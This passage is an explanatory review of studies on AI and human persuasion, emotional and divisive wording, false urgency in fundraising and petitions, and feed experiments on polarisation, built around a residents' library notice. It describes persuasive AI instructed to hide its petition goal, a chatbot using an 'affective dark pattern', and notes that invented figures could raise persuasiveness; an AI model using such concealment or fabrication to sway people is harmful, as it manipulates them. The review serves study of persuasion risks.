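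A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them and could win bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while AI instructed to use facts moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

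The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as debaters who had by then received about eight hours of coaching. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, the result doesn't prove that the claims made the difference. In a statistical comparison, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

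Emphatic language doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this didn't shrink its lead. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

"Information" in this research means checkable claims, whether or not they are true. Participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. A writer could therefore make the library notice more persuasive, and less honest, by adding invented attendance figures in a calm tone.

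These two studies come from overlapping teams, and an independent team found a less consistent pattern. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total, using the fact-based instruction from *Levers*. In the first, that instruction had no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. On university fees for illegal immigrants, the plain request raised the share of supporters by 21.0 percentage points and the fact-based one by 19.6. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.3 and 13.9.

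The instruction to use facts didn't help every model. It cut GPT-4.1's average effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other three models improved by 0.7 to 1.8 points. A capable model may already include plenty of facts without being told to, and pushing for more could make it tedious, but that is a guess.

### Why older and newer comparisons disagree

The defeat of the champion debaters seems to clash with a review published only months earlier. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

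g = c × (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and c is a correction close to 1 that matters mainly in small samples. A g of 0.5 would mean AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders by half a standard deviation. The combined g was 0.02, which is practically zero and well within what chance would produce.

That average hides real differences between the studies, which the review estimates account for about 76% of the variation in results, with chance explaining the rest. The review's search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, and five of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. An older model sending one message can be about as persuasive as a person, while a newer model holding a long, fact-filled conversation can be more persuasive.

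For the library group, the tie is the more relevant result, because a notice has room for only a few facts. The group might include how many people use the library on Sundays and what it would cost to stay open. If the rate of 0.3 points per claim in conversations also held for notices, three extra facts would move readers by about one point, a modest gain that the group could make without antagonising the newcomers.

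### Distrust of displayed emotion

Emotional language can also make people trust a writer less. For *Emotions on Our Screens*, Talbot Andrews, Lauren Olson and Yanna Krupnikov ran six pre-registered experiments with nearly 6,400 people. Participants saw simulated news reports, text messages and TikTok posts in which someone expressed fear or sadness about climate change, and rated them less authentic and less appropriate than neutral versions, even when they agreed with the speaker. They were most sceptical when they could see a sad face.

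The Neuroscience News headline *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* overstates the evidence. The ratings were of the speaker's display of emotion, not the reader's opinion of climate change. People who saw an emotional post were no less worried about the climate, so they seem to have distrusted the speaker but not the cause.

Andrews also distinguishes between expressing emotion and causing it. In an interview carried by Neuroscience News, Andrews calls making people emotional "a great way to motivate them to care about an issue". In the library notice, "We are heartbroken" would express an emotion, while a description of a child at the locked door would try to cause one. The experiments give reason for caution about sentences that express emotion. They tested fear and sadness, so they provide little evidence about how readers judge someone who is angry at a group.

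A direct insult might do more damage. In the *Polarization Dynamics* simulation, adding a dismissive sentence to a post cut disagreeing simulated readers' average movement towards the writer from 0.23 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. But the result comes from AI agents, not people, and from a single post with 60 responses to each version.

In the same simulation's broader tests, the agents also responded to an opposing message by moving further towards their own side between 27% and 40% of the time, depending on the model, which people may or may not do. The insult was aimed at the readers the post was meant to persuade, whereas the divisive library notice insults newcomers in front of long-standing residents, who might not mind.

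### The case for emotion

The best evidence that emotion can change minds comes from *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), an unfinished draft that reports two large US experiments. Just before the 2024 presidential election, some participants watched short videos of people trapped in California wildfires, with a commentary about corruption and corporate greed. They also answered loaded questions, including what made people "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China. The comparison group saw no video and answered neutral questions.

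People in the negative-emotion group reported more anger and outrage. They became more supportive of protectionist trade policy, tighter immigration rules and redistribution from rich to poor, but they didn't become more populist. Videos of peaceful landscapes, combined with questions that invited optimism, had little effect on policy preferences.

The researchers chose videos unrelated to most of the policies so that any change in opinion would come from the emotion itself. The loaded questions undermine that design, because someone who has just spent a minute listing reasons to be angry about trade with China has been thinking about arguments for tariffs, and might support them more without feeling any angrier. The commentary on corporate greed could likewise have made a case for redistribution.

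The other experiment compared anger with fear. One video, meant to frighten people, showed the devastation of the wildfires. A second, meant to anger them, added that an energy company, PG&E, had started a fire by failing to replace worn-out equipment, and that the government had let it off lightly. The second video strengthened belief in human-caused climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to change personal habits, while the first had no significant effect on any of these.

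The angry video also gave viewers more information about what had gone wrong and who was responsible, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra persuasion came from the anger, the facts about PG&E or having someone to blame. Messages often combine all three, because people usually need a reason to be angry.

This also suggests why rewording alone might persuade less than expected. The video gave viewers a documented culprit, whereas a model that only replaces "close" with "rob" makes a message sound like an accusation without giving grounds for one. In the fallacy study, where the rewrites kept the same weak arguments, readers who felt angry found the arguments less convincing. Anger may make a message more persuasive when the message gives people a good reason to be angry and less persuasive when it doesn't, although no experiment here has tested that directly.

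### From sharing to persuading

Charged posts can spread without being persuasive. Algan and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether the two go together, because the researchers also analysed what people shared on Twitter. Angry posts from the official party accounts got 37% more retweets than unemotional ones. In a separate set of posts about climate change, anger was associated with about 50% more retweets and fear with about 19% more.

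The findings on sharing and persuasion agree for anger but not for fear. Climate posts expressing fear spread further, but the frightening video changed no opinions. This isn't a strict comparison, because it sets tweets against a video, but it is still a good reason not to treat retweet counts as a measure of persuasion.

A slightly less convincing message could change more minds in total if it reaches a much larger audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them.

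Suppose 1,000 people read the plain library notice, 300 of them are undecided, and it moves each undecided reader by 3 points. Suppose also that the charged version has 44% more readers, in line with the extra sharing predicted for three more moral-emotional words, but moves each undecided reader by only 2 points. If the mix of readers stays the same, the total movement is:

Plain: 300 × 3 = 900

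Charged: 432 × 2 = 864

The two totals are almost equal. But charged posts seem to spread mainly among people who already agree. If none of the extra readers is undecided, the charged version's total falls to 300 × 2 = 600, a third less than the plain version's. The group could still easily conclude that the charged version had worked better, because it would get more shares.

The calculation leaves out readers who already agree, but their views can also shift. Bai and colleagues found that AI messages had a slightly larger effect on people who were more supportive to begin with. Messages aimed at existing supporters may therefore strengthen their views, even if they win few new ones.

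It also doesn't account for effects fading over time. Five to ten months after the conversations in the expert study, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effects of written messages fade similarly, a single burst of attention may matter less than reminding people shortly before the council decides.

Researchers could settle much of this by testing a human draft, an ordinary AI edit and a charged AI edit that all contain the same facts, but the differences are likely to be small. Bai and colleagues' first experiment had about 300 people per condition, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2.85 points. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 300 × 2.85², or roughly 2,400 people for each version. A university team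 could manage that, but the library group would have to guess which version changes more minds, and the easiest figures for it to find would be share counts.

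## Whether charged wording triggers quick action

Many readers of the library notice will already want Sunday opening, so the residents' group only needs to get them to sign a petition or write to the council. The urgent version of the notice ("Share this now, before you do anything else!") is also meant to get them to act before thinking. Researchers have good evidence on whether messages get people to act, but much less on whether those people act without thinking.

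### What makes a response impulsive

A response is impulsive if it is fast, driven by a feeling and made with little checking. Often the person wouldn't endorse it later. This is close to how psychologists use the word. Hüpen, Henn and Habel (2021), in *Adaptation and validation of a German version of the Dickman impulsivity inventory*, quote a professional society's definition that begins "behavior without adequate thought". *Problematic Facebook use and problematic video gaming as mediators* cites a view that impulsive action has two parts, an urge and a lack of restraint. A message could strengthen the urge to respond by stirring up anger at the newcomers, or leave less time for restraint by setting a deadline of tonight.

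The definition includes "often" because some quick decisions turn out well. Hüpen and colleagues tested a questionnaire that separates dysfunctional impulsivity (acting without forethought when this causes trouble) from functional impulsivity (deciding quickly when speed helps). Among 543 German-speaking adults, the correlation between the two was −0.04, so people who make good snap decisions are no more or less likely than others to make bad ones. However, the questionnaire measures people's habits, not how messages affect them.

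To show that a message triggers impulsive action, a study would have to record how quickly people acted, what they felt and whether they looked at the details first. It could also let them withdraw a day later. Most studies record only the action. Meta's AdLlama increased clicks, which are among the quickest actions people can take, but nobody asked people whether they were glad they had clicked.

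### Signing petitions after talking to an AI

The strongest evidence on action comes from two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI was told not to reveal that it wanted a signature. The petitions were on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and police use of facial recognition.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, conversations with the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. People who had these conversations also gave about 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with that organisation when offered the chance to switch it to another charity. The weakest result came from a tedious task in which each click, up to 100, earned the organisation 3p. People who had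 talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Perhaps a short conversation is better at prompting one easy act than at sustaining effort.

The second experiment, which collected 9,950 responses in March 2026, compared eight strategies. About 1,000 people talked to an AI using each strategy, and about 2,000 had a neutral conversation.

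| Strategy | Instruction to the AI | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any mix of the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
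| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how failing to act would feel | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action can achieve | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

The paper shows the result for emotional activation as a point on a chart, without printing the number. The range in the table follows from the ranking, and the average narrows it a little. The overall rise was 19.7 points, so if the eight groups were equal in size, the four strategies without a printed figure averaged:

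(8 × 19.7 − 23.7 − 21.2 − 20.6 − 16.2) / 4 ≈ 19.0

Emotional activation therefore probably raised signing by about 19 points. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that emotional activation worked better than the other strategies. The experiment's closest comparison between a charged appeal and a calm one is emotional activation against plain information about the issue. Emotional activation did better by at most 4.4 points, and with 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points. It also mixed empathy with outrage, so the effect of outrage alone is unknown.

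The best single strategy was implementation intentions, which are "if-then" plans such as "If I'm in the library on Saturday, I'll sign the sheet at the front desk." A person who makes one has thought about the action before doing it, which is close to the opposite of acting on impulse. None of the eight strategies imposed a deadline, so the experiment didn't test the main device in the urgent library notice.

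Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. Similarly, in the first experiment, prompts to give information about the petition raised support for it by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but the two raised signing by almost the same amount (12 and 13 points). When people said they had learned more from a conversation, it tended to change opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but not to produce more signatures (−0.15, which could easily be chance).

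One likely reason is that the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who didn't need more reasons. They may have needed only a reminder or a form in front of them, which would also explain why such different strategies produced similar results. For the library group, this suggests sending undecided residents a notice with facts and supporters one with a clear, easy request.

These signatures don't seem impulsive, because people signed only after a whole conversation, had to agree to receive emails and could give up at any stage. But some may have signed just to be agreeable, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask later whether people stood by their signatures.

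### Conversations outside the laboratory

The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, while people who receive a notice are not. Political campaigns in the United States now use AI to answer voters' text messages, which gives some idea of how many people will talk to an AI without being paid. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports figures from a partner at Vector Political, which sells such a service. About 5% to 10% of people reply to a text, and 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages.

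At those rates, 1,000 texts would lead to 5 to 20 long conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign would gain one to four signatures. The rates may also be optimistic, since a seller has reason to quote good figures. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people's attention may limit this kind of persuasion more than the choice of technique does.

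### Giving money

In a later experiment, part of the study that compared AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had 18 professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each try to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

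The AI's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve, and didn't call for outrage or pressure. This approach resembles "information on impact", which did about as well as the emotional strategies in the petition experiment. Charged wording evidently wasn't needed to raise donations, but this experiment didn't test an emotional version, which might have raised more.

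About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new decision about donating. The earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on it. They seem to have produced one-time gifts but no lasting habit of giving. This doesn't mean that people regretted their gifts, since someone can be glad to have given once and still decline the next time.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) varied a chatbot's emotional tone while it asked for charitable donations. The overall differences between versions weren't statistically significant, although people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot gave more than those who talked to an optimistic one. Those who talked to the pessimistic chatbot also felt worse and less in control. The paper calls this an "affective dark pattern", after the term for website designs that trick or steer people into choices. The donation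 result is too uncertain to support much, but the lower sense of control is one of the few measurements in this research related to how people felt about being persuaded.

Pushy wording may even work against the writer. University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues of messages that appeal to moral duty. These appeals had a small positive effect on behaviour. They worked better when they stressed what is wrong with failing to act, or mentioned that most other people do the right thing. They worked worse when the language was assertive, which the researchers think threatens people's sense of making their own choices. A library notice that says "Share this now, before you do anything else!" is highly assertive. However, the meta-analysis found no condition in which a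 moral appeal did harm overall.

### Outrage and petition signatures

In those experiments, charged appeals were about as effective as calmer ones at getting people to act. Outside the laboratory, outrage seems to help a petition spread without bringing in more signatures. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,286,442 posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Software scored each post for moral outrage and for other features, such as group-identity words ("we", "us") and goal-directed language. The researchers averaged these scores for each petition and compared them with its likes, reposts and signatures.

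In *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, Dolan (2025) reports that posts with more outrage got more likes and reposts, but the petitions they linked to didn't get more signatures. Goal-directed phrases such as "we act now", words of group identity and words of kindness were associated with more signatures but not with more sharing.

It's odd that extra sharing brought no extra signatures, because more people must have seen the link. The researchers used a mediation analysis to split the relationship in two:

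Total effect = (effect of outrage on sharing × effect of sharing on signatures) + direct effect

Leach and colleagues found that a more outraged tone had a positive effect on signatures through sharing and a negative direct effect. Such effects can cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a more outraged tone brings 20 extra reposts and each repost brings half a signature, adding 10 signatures. If the tone also directly reduces signatures by 10, the total effect is zero.

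Leach suggests that condemning an injustice may satisfy people enough that they feel they have done their part. That could be true, but the negative direct effect could occur without it. If two petitions' posts get 1,000 reposts each, one because the cause is popular and the other because its posts are angry, the popular cause will probably collect more signatures, even if the anger put nobody off. Signature totals also include people who found the petition by email or on Change.org and never saw a post on X.

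*Mobilizing grievances in the internet age*, a study of national petitions in South Korea from 2017 to 2022, suggests the opposite. Petitions that reached the required number of signatures typically appealed to moral emotions, and many asked the authorities to catch a perpetrator on a victim's behalf. The emotion in this study was in the petitions themselves, whereas Leach and colleagues measured it in posts about petitions. A reader who opens an angry petition learns what happened and what the signature is for, but may learn neither from an angry post.

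Both studies are observational, so neither can show what would happen if the library group reworded its own post. But they are a reason for the group to count signatures as well as shares.

### Sharing without reading

Sharing a link without opening it is closer to acting without checking than signing is, and Facebook has recorded how often people do it. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) used these records to test whether outrage is associated with unread sharing. They define outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. The full study covered more than a million Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments.

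They compared the number of "angry" reactions to each link with the number of times people shared it unread. The coefficients, where a positive number means that more anger went with more unread shares, were:

| Facebook links | Unreliable news sources | Trustworthy news sources |
|---|---|---|
| Posted by a Russian influence operation, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| From websites that operation had used, 2020–21 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
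| Posted by users who shared unreliable sources, 2020–21 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Angry reactions were associated with more unread shares in every dataset, slightly more strongly for unreliable sources. But the researchers counted unread shares without calculating their proportion of all shares. Angry reactions were also associated with more shares in total, and a link that people share more will usually collect more unread shares too. The figures therefore don't show that angry readers are less likely to open an article before sharing it. McLoughlin and colleagues also found similar results for every other emotional reaction, including love, so the pattern isn't specific to outrage.

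*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts and found that people had shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them. They did this more often when the content was politically extreme or matched their own views. Sharing without clicking is not necessarily thoughtless, since someone may have read the article elsewhere first.

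In one experiment by McLoughlin and colleagues, 730 Americans rated how likely they were to share 20 headlines, some true and some false. They were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, whether or not these were true. In a second experiment, 745 people judged whether similar headlines were accurate, and outrage made no significant difference to how well they told true from false. People who share news that provokes outrage may therefore be able to judge its accuracy but not be concerned with it at that moment. If so, prompts that remind people about accuracy may do little to slow the sharing of such news.

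The researchers chose existing headlines, some more outrageous than others, and didn't reword them, so the stories differed as well as the language. An AI rewrite that makes a dull story sound outrageous might not have the same effect.

### False deadlines in fundraising

Political fundraisers have extensive experience with urgent wording, and they keep testing it. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* covered more than 3,000 campaigns and organisations and measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three of them deceive recipients through the email's layout, for example with false "from" lines, and the median active sender used such tactics 5% of the time. The other three, which include clickbait, were far more common. They exploit curiosity and pressure people to open the message. Once opened, an email can deceive recipients further, for example with misleading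 claims that someone will match a donation.

The researchers also showed, by collecting emails in different parts of the United States, that senders A/B test these tactics. Those senders presumably keep the versions that do best, so the tactics probably get emails opened. But the study measured how often senders used the tactics, not how much money they raised, and people who open an email may still not give.

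There are signs that false urgency hurts senders in the long run. Sludge's *The Democrats Won't Stop Spamming* (2025) reports that more than a hundred Democratic strategists wrote to ActBlue, the party's main donation platform, in December 2024 to warn that fake deadlines and similar pressure could alienate the party's own supporters. The former Obama adviser Dan Pfeiffer argued that consultants have an incentive to exhaust contact lists for "short-term returns". Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026* reports that a growing number of candidates have stopped using fake deadlines and dubious matching offers.

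These are the opinions of people in the business, and nobody has published a test comparing years of honest appeals with years of false ones. Not everyone has been convinced, either. MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) found urgent emails still going out in large numbers in July 2026, with subject lines such as "Please read before deleting."

A/B tests may be part of the reason. A test that ends after a day records the extra opens but not the supporters who unsubscribe later, so a model trained on those results would not account for that loss.

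### A true and urgent warning

Suppose the town council texts everyone: "The river will flood Mill Lane within the hour. Leave NOW." This message is impulse-driving because it frightens people, gives them a deadline and asks them to act before checking. If the warning is true, they will later be glad they obeyed, which makes leaving a case of functional impulsivity.

Scam texts have the same form. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that scammers pose as a bank, a delivery company or a public body, then create urgency or fear with claims of an unpaid bill or a problem with a parcel. Recipients can't tell from capital letters and deadlines which kind of message they have received. The important questions are whether the deadline is real and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

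Let p be the probability that the message is true, D the harm done by stopping to check if it is true, and C the cost of acting at once if it is false. Acting at once is the better choice when:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + D).

For the flood, say a delay would do 100 units of harm and a needless trip to higher ground would do 2. Leaving at once makes sense if the warning has more than a 2/102, or roughly 2%, chance of being true. For the text about a frozen bank account, a ten-minute call to the bank might do 1 unit of harm, while giving a password to a thief would do 500. Acting at once would make sense only if the reader were more than 99.8% sure that the text was real.

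The urgent library notice fails this test no matter how sure the reader is. The library will keep opening on Sundays until 1 March, so a resident loses nothing by spending ten minutes checking the council's website before sharing the notice. D is therefore zero, and acting at once has no advantage. If the council were voting that night, the same wording would be a fair warning.

By the same sum, false deadlines could also harm people who never fall for them. Each one gives readers a reason to lower p for the next urgent message, even if that message is true. Someone who has had fifty "final notices" from campaigns may ignore a flood warning and stay on Mill Lane until the water arrives.

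## Whether divisive messages make readers more hostile

A long-standing resident could read the divisive library notice, ignore the petition and keep the same view on Sunday opening, but come to like the newcomers less. Share counts, opinion surveys and signatures would not measure that change.

### Dislike, disagreement and mistaken beliefs

"Polarisation" can mean a change in feelings, in opinions or in beliefs about the other side. Affective polarisation concerns feelings, whereas issue polarisation grows when the two groups' opinions on Sunday opening move further apart. Residents may also overestimate how much the newcomers disagree with them, for example by guessing that 70% of newcomers want the library closed on Sundays when the true figure is 20%.

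A message can increase hostility between groups without changing anyone's position on the issue. "The newcomers on the hill never cared about our library" gives readers no reason to change their minds about the library's opening hours, but it could make residents dislike newcomers more and underestimate how much they care about the library. Newcomers who read it may in turn overestimate how many residents resent them. William Brady and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023).

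The tone of people's writing is a poor substitute for asking them how hostile they feel. Political comments on Reddit became less hostile after ChatGPT's release, but Wang and colleagues warn that text alone can't show whether the users did. Some may have felt just as hostile but used a model to soften their wording.

### How the feeling thermometer works

In the experiment on X described below, Democrats answered the usual short question, "At the moment, how do you feel about Republicans?", and Republicans answered the same question about Democrats. They used a slider from cold (0) to warm (100), with the midpoint labelled "no feeling at all". The slider started empty and displayed no number, so that it wouldn't suggest an answer.

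A reader's rating of the other side measures hostility more directly than the gap between their ratings of the two sides. Suppose a resident rates long-standing residents at 80 and newcomers at 40, a gap of 40. A notice that lowers the rating of newcomers to 35 widens the gap to 45, but so does one that raises the rating of long-standing residents to 85. The second notice makes the reader fonder of long-standing residents without increasing hostility to newcomers.

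### Re-ranking people's feeds on X

The best evidence that divisive posts make people more hostile comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their 2024 draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method in detail. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered the posts in their "For You" feed on X.

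A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

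A post counted as polarising if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, such posts made up about 10.6% of the average feed.

For the first three days everyone saw an ordinary feed. For the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted extra polarising posts that fitted the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. These are the effects compared with the control groups, with feelings and emotions on scales from 0 to 100:

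| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The direction of the effect on warmth is fairly well supported, because opposite changes to the feed produced opposite changes in feeling. Its size is much less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the gain in warmth after the experiment and 0.17 to 4.79 points for the loss. The effects didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

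In an exploratory analysis, three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings by the end: hostility towards the other party, opposition to cooperation and biased judgement of facts. The divisive library notice contains a local version of the hostility.

The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the short surveys inside the feed. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotions were probably short-lived. But the later survey was less sensitive and could have missed a real difference, because it asked people to recall how often they had felt each emotion during the week, on a five-point scale.

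### What happened to engagement

Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reposted what they saw. The researchers take this as a sign that a platform could show fewer polarising posts without losing much activity.

The experiment offers only weak evidence that polarising posts increase reposting. People who saw extra polarising posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but reposts are so rare and uneven that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a shift of about two points in warmth, but it may have been too small to measure reposting well.

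Polarising posts also got no more engagement than other political posts, even though Rathje and colleagues linked each word about the other side to 67% more sharing. One possible reason for the difference is that share totals also reflect how many people saw a post, whereas the extension recorded what individuals did with the posts they saw. The two studies also defined hostile content differently.

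### Three years of change in a week

Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects with the long decline in Americans' warmth towards the opposing party. By their estimate, the gain of 2.11 points equals about 3 years of that decline in reverse, and the loss of 2.48 points equals about 3.6 years of it. Both figures imply a decline of roughly 0.7 points a year:

2.11 / 0.7 ≈ 3 years

The comparison makes a small number easier to picture, but it is just as uncertain. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.7 gives a range from about two and a half months to nearly six years. The historical decline also lasted, whereas the researchers measured their effect the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison doesn't mean that a week of calmer posts reversed three years of that decline.

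Multiplying the weekly effect won't predict the effect over a year. If every week added another 2.11 points, a person who started at 0 would reach 100 in 48 weeks. The effect must level off at some point, but a seven-day test can't show when. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*). Both are plausible, since people may get used to hostile posts, or a colder view of the other party may lead them to follow angrier accounts.

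### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Larger and longer experiments had found almost no effect. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to change what consenting users saw, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook showed a randomly chosen half of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources made up 36.2% of the content this half saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, on how extreme people's views were, or on any of the six other main measures.

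Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, but neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed significantly over three months. In another experiment, reducing the number of reshared posts also left political attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

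In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on the project in *Nature*, Garcia (2023) wrote that the results "expose the limits" of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. That was a fair reading in 2023, but the later experiment on X suggests that the limits depend on which posts a platform moves up or down the feed.

### Why the results differ

The Facebook experiment barely changed the amount of hostile content. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by who had shared them, not by what they said, so a like-minded friend's holiday photos counted the same as an angry rant. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or by about one post a day. On X, the extension removed most of the polarising posts, which had filled a tenth of the feed. That is a drop of close to ten percentage points, compared with about a third of a point on Facebook, though the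 comparison is rough because "uncivil" and "polarising" are different categories.

Political content also made up a smaller share of what people saw on Facebook, at 6.9% of views for the median user. It averaged 32% for the participants on X, whom the researchers had screened to make sure they saw some.

On Facebook, newest-first feeds showed people less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. If the first change made people less hostile and the second made them more hostile, average hostility might not change. Guess and colleagues' result is good evidence about the combined effect of these changes, but it provides little evidence about the effect of any one change.

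The choice of platform can't explain everything, because another experiment on X also found no effect on hostility. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but it didn't change a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

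X's algorithm also changed many things at once, showing people more entertainment, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues was the only one of these to target hostile political posts specifically, and the only one to change how people felt about the other party.

Switching the algorithm on had a political effect, but switching it off did not. One likely reason is that people had begun following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept seeing their posts afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could also explain the Facebook and Instagram results, since those users had been on algorithmic feeds for years before the experiments.

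Adding a divisive post may also affect readers more than removing one. On X, the extension moved an average of 85 posts per person per day out of the way in one experiment and inserted only 11 in the other, yet the effects on warmth were about the same size. This is weak evidence, because a few heavy users inflate both averages and the margins of error are wide. Nyhan and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own study, in which, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content. The difference would matter for AI tuning because people who use a model to write divisive messages add to what others see.

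The results may be closer to each other than they look. Assuming people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a two-point change equals 0.1 standard deviations. That is around the smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, although their estimate was nearer to zero. The most reasonable reading of these experiments is that general changes to a feed do little to reduce hostility. A large change in the number of openly hostile posts does have an effect, perhaps of a few points, at least for a week and among partisans.

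### Rewriting the news with AI

None of the feed experiments compared two wordings of the same message. When the extension pushed a hostile post down, another post took its place, perhaps on an unrelated topic. The library group, however, wants to know what happens when readers see the divisive notice instead of the plain one.

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, came closer to testing this. They used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite one news article about emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. The four versions combined a neutral or highly emotional tone with balanced or one-sided views. Two other models and three political scientists checked the rewrites. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

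Readers rated their emotions from 1 to 5, before learning that AI had altered the article:

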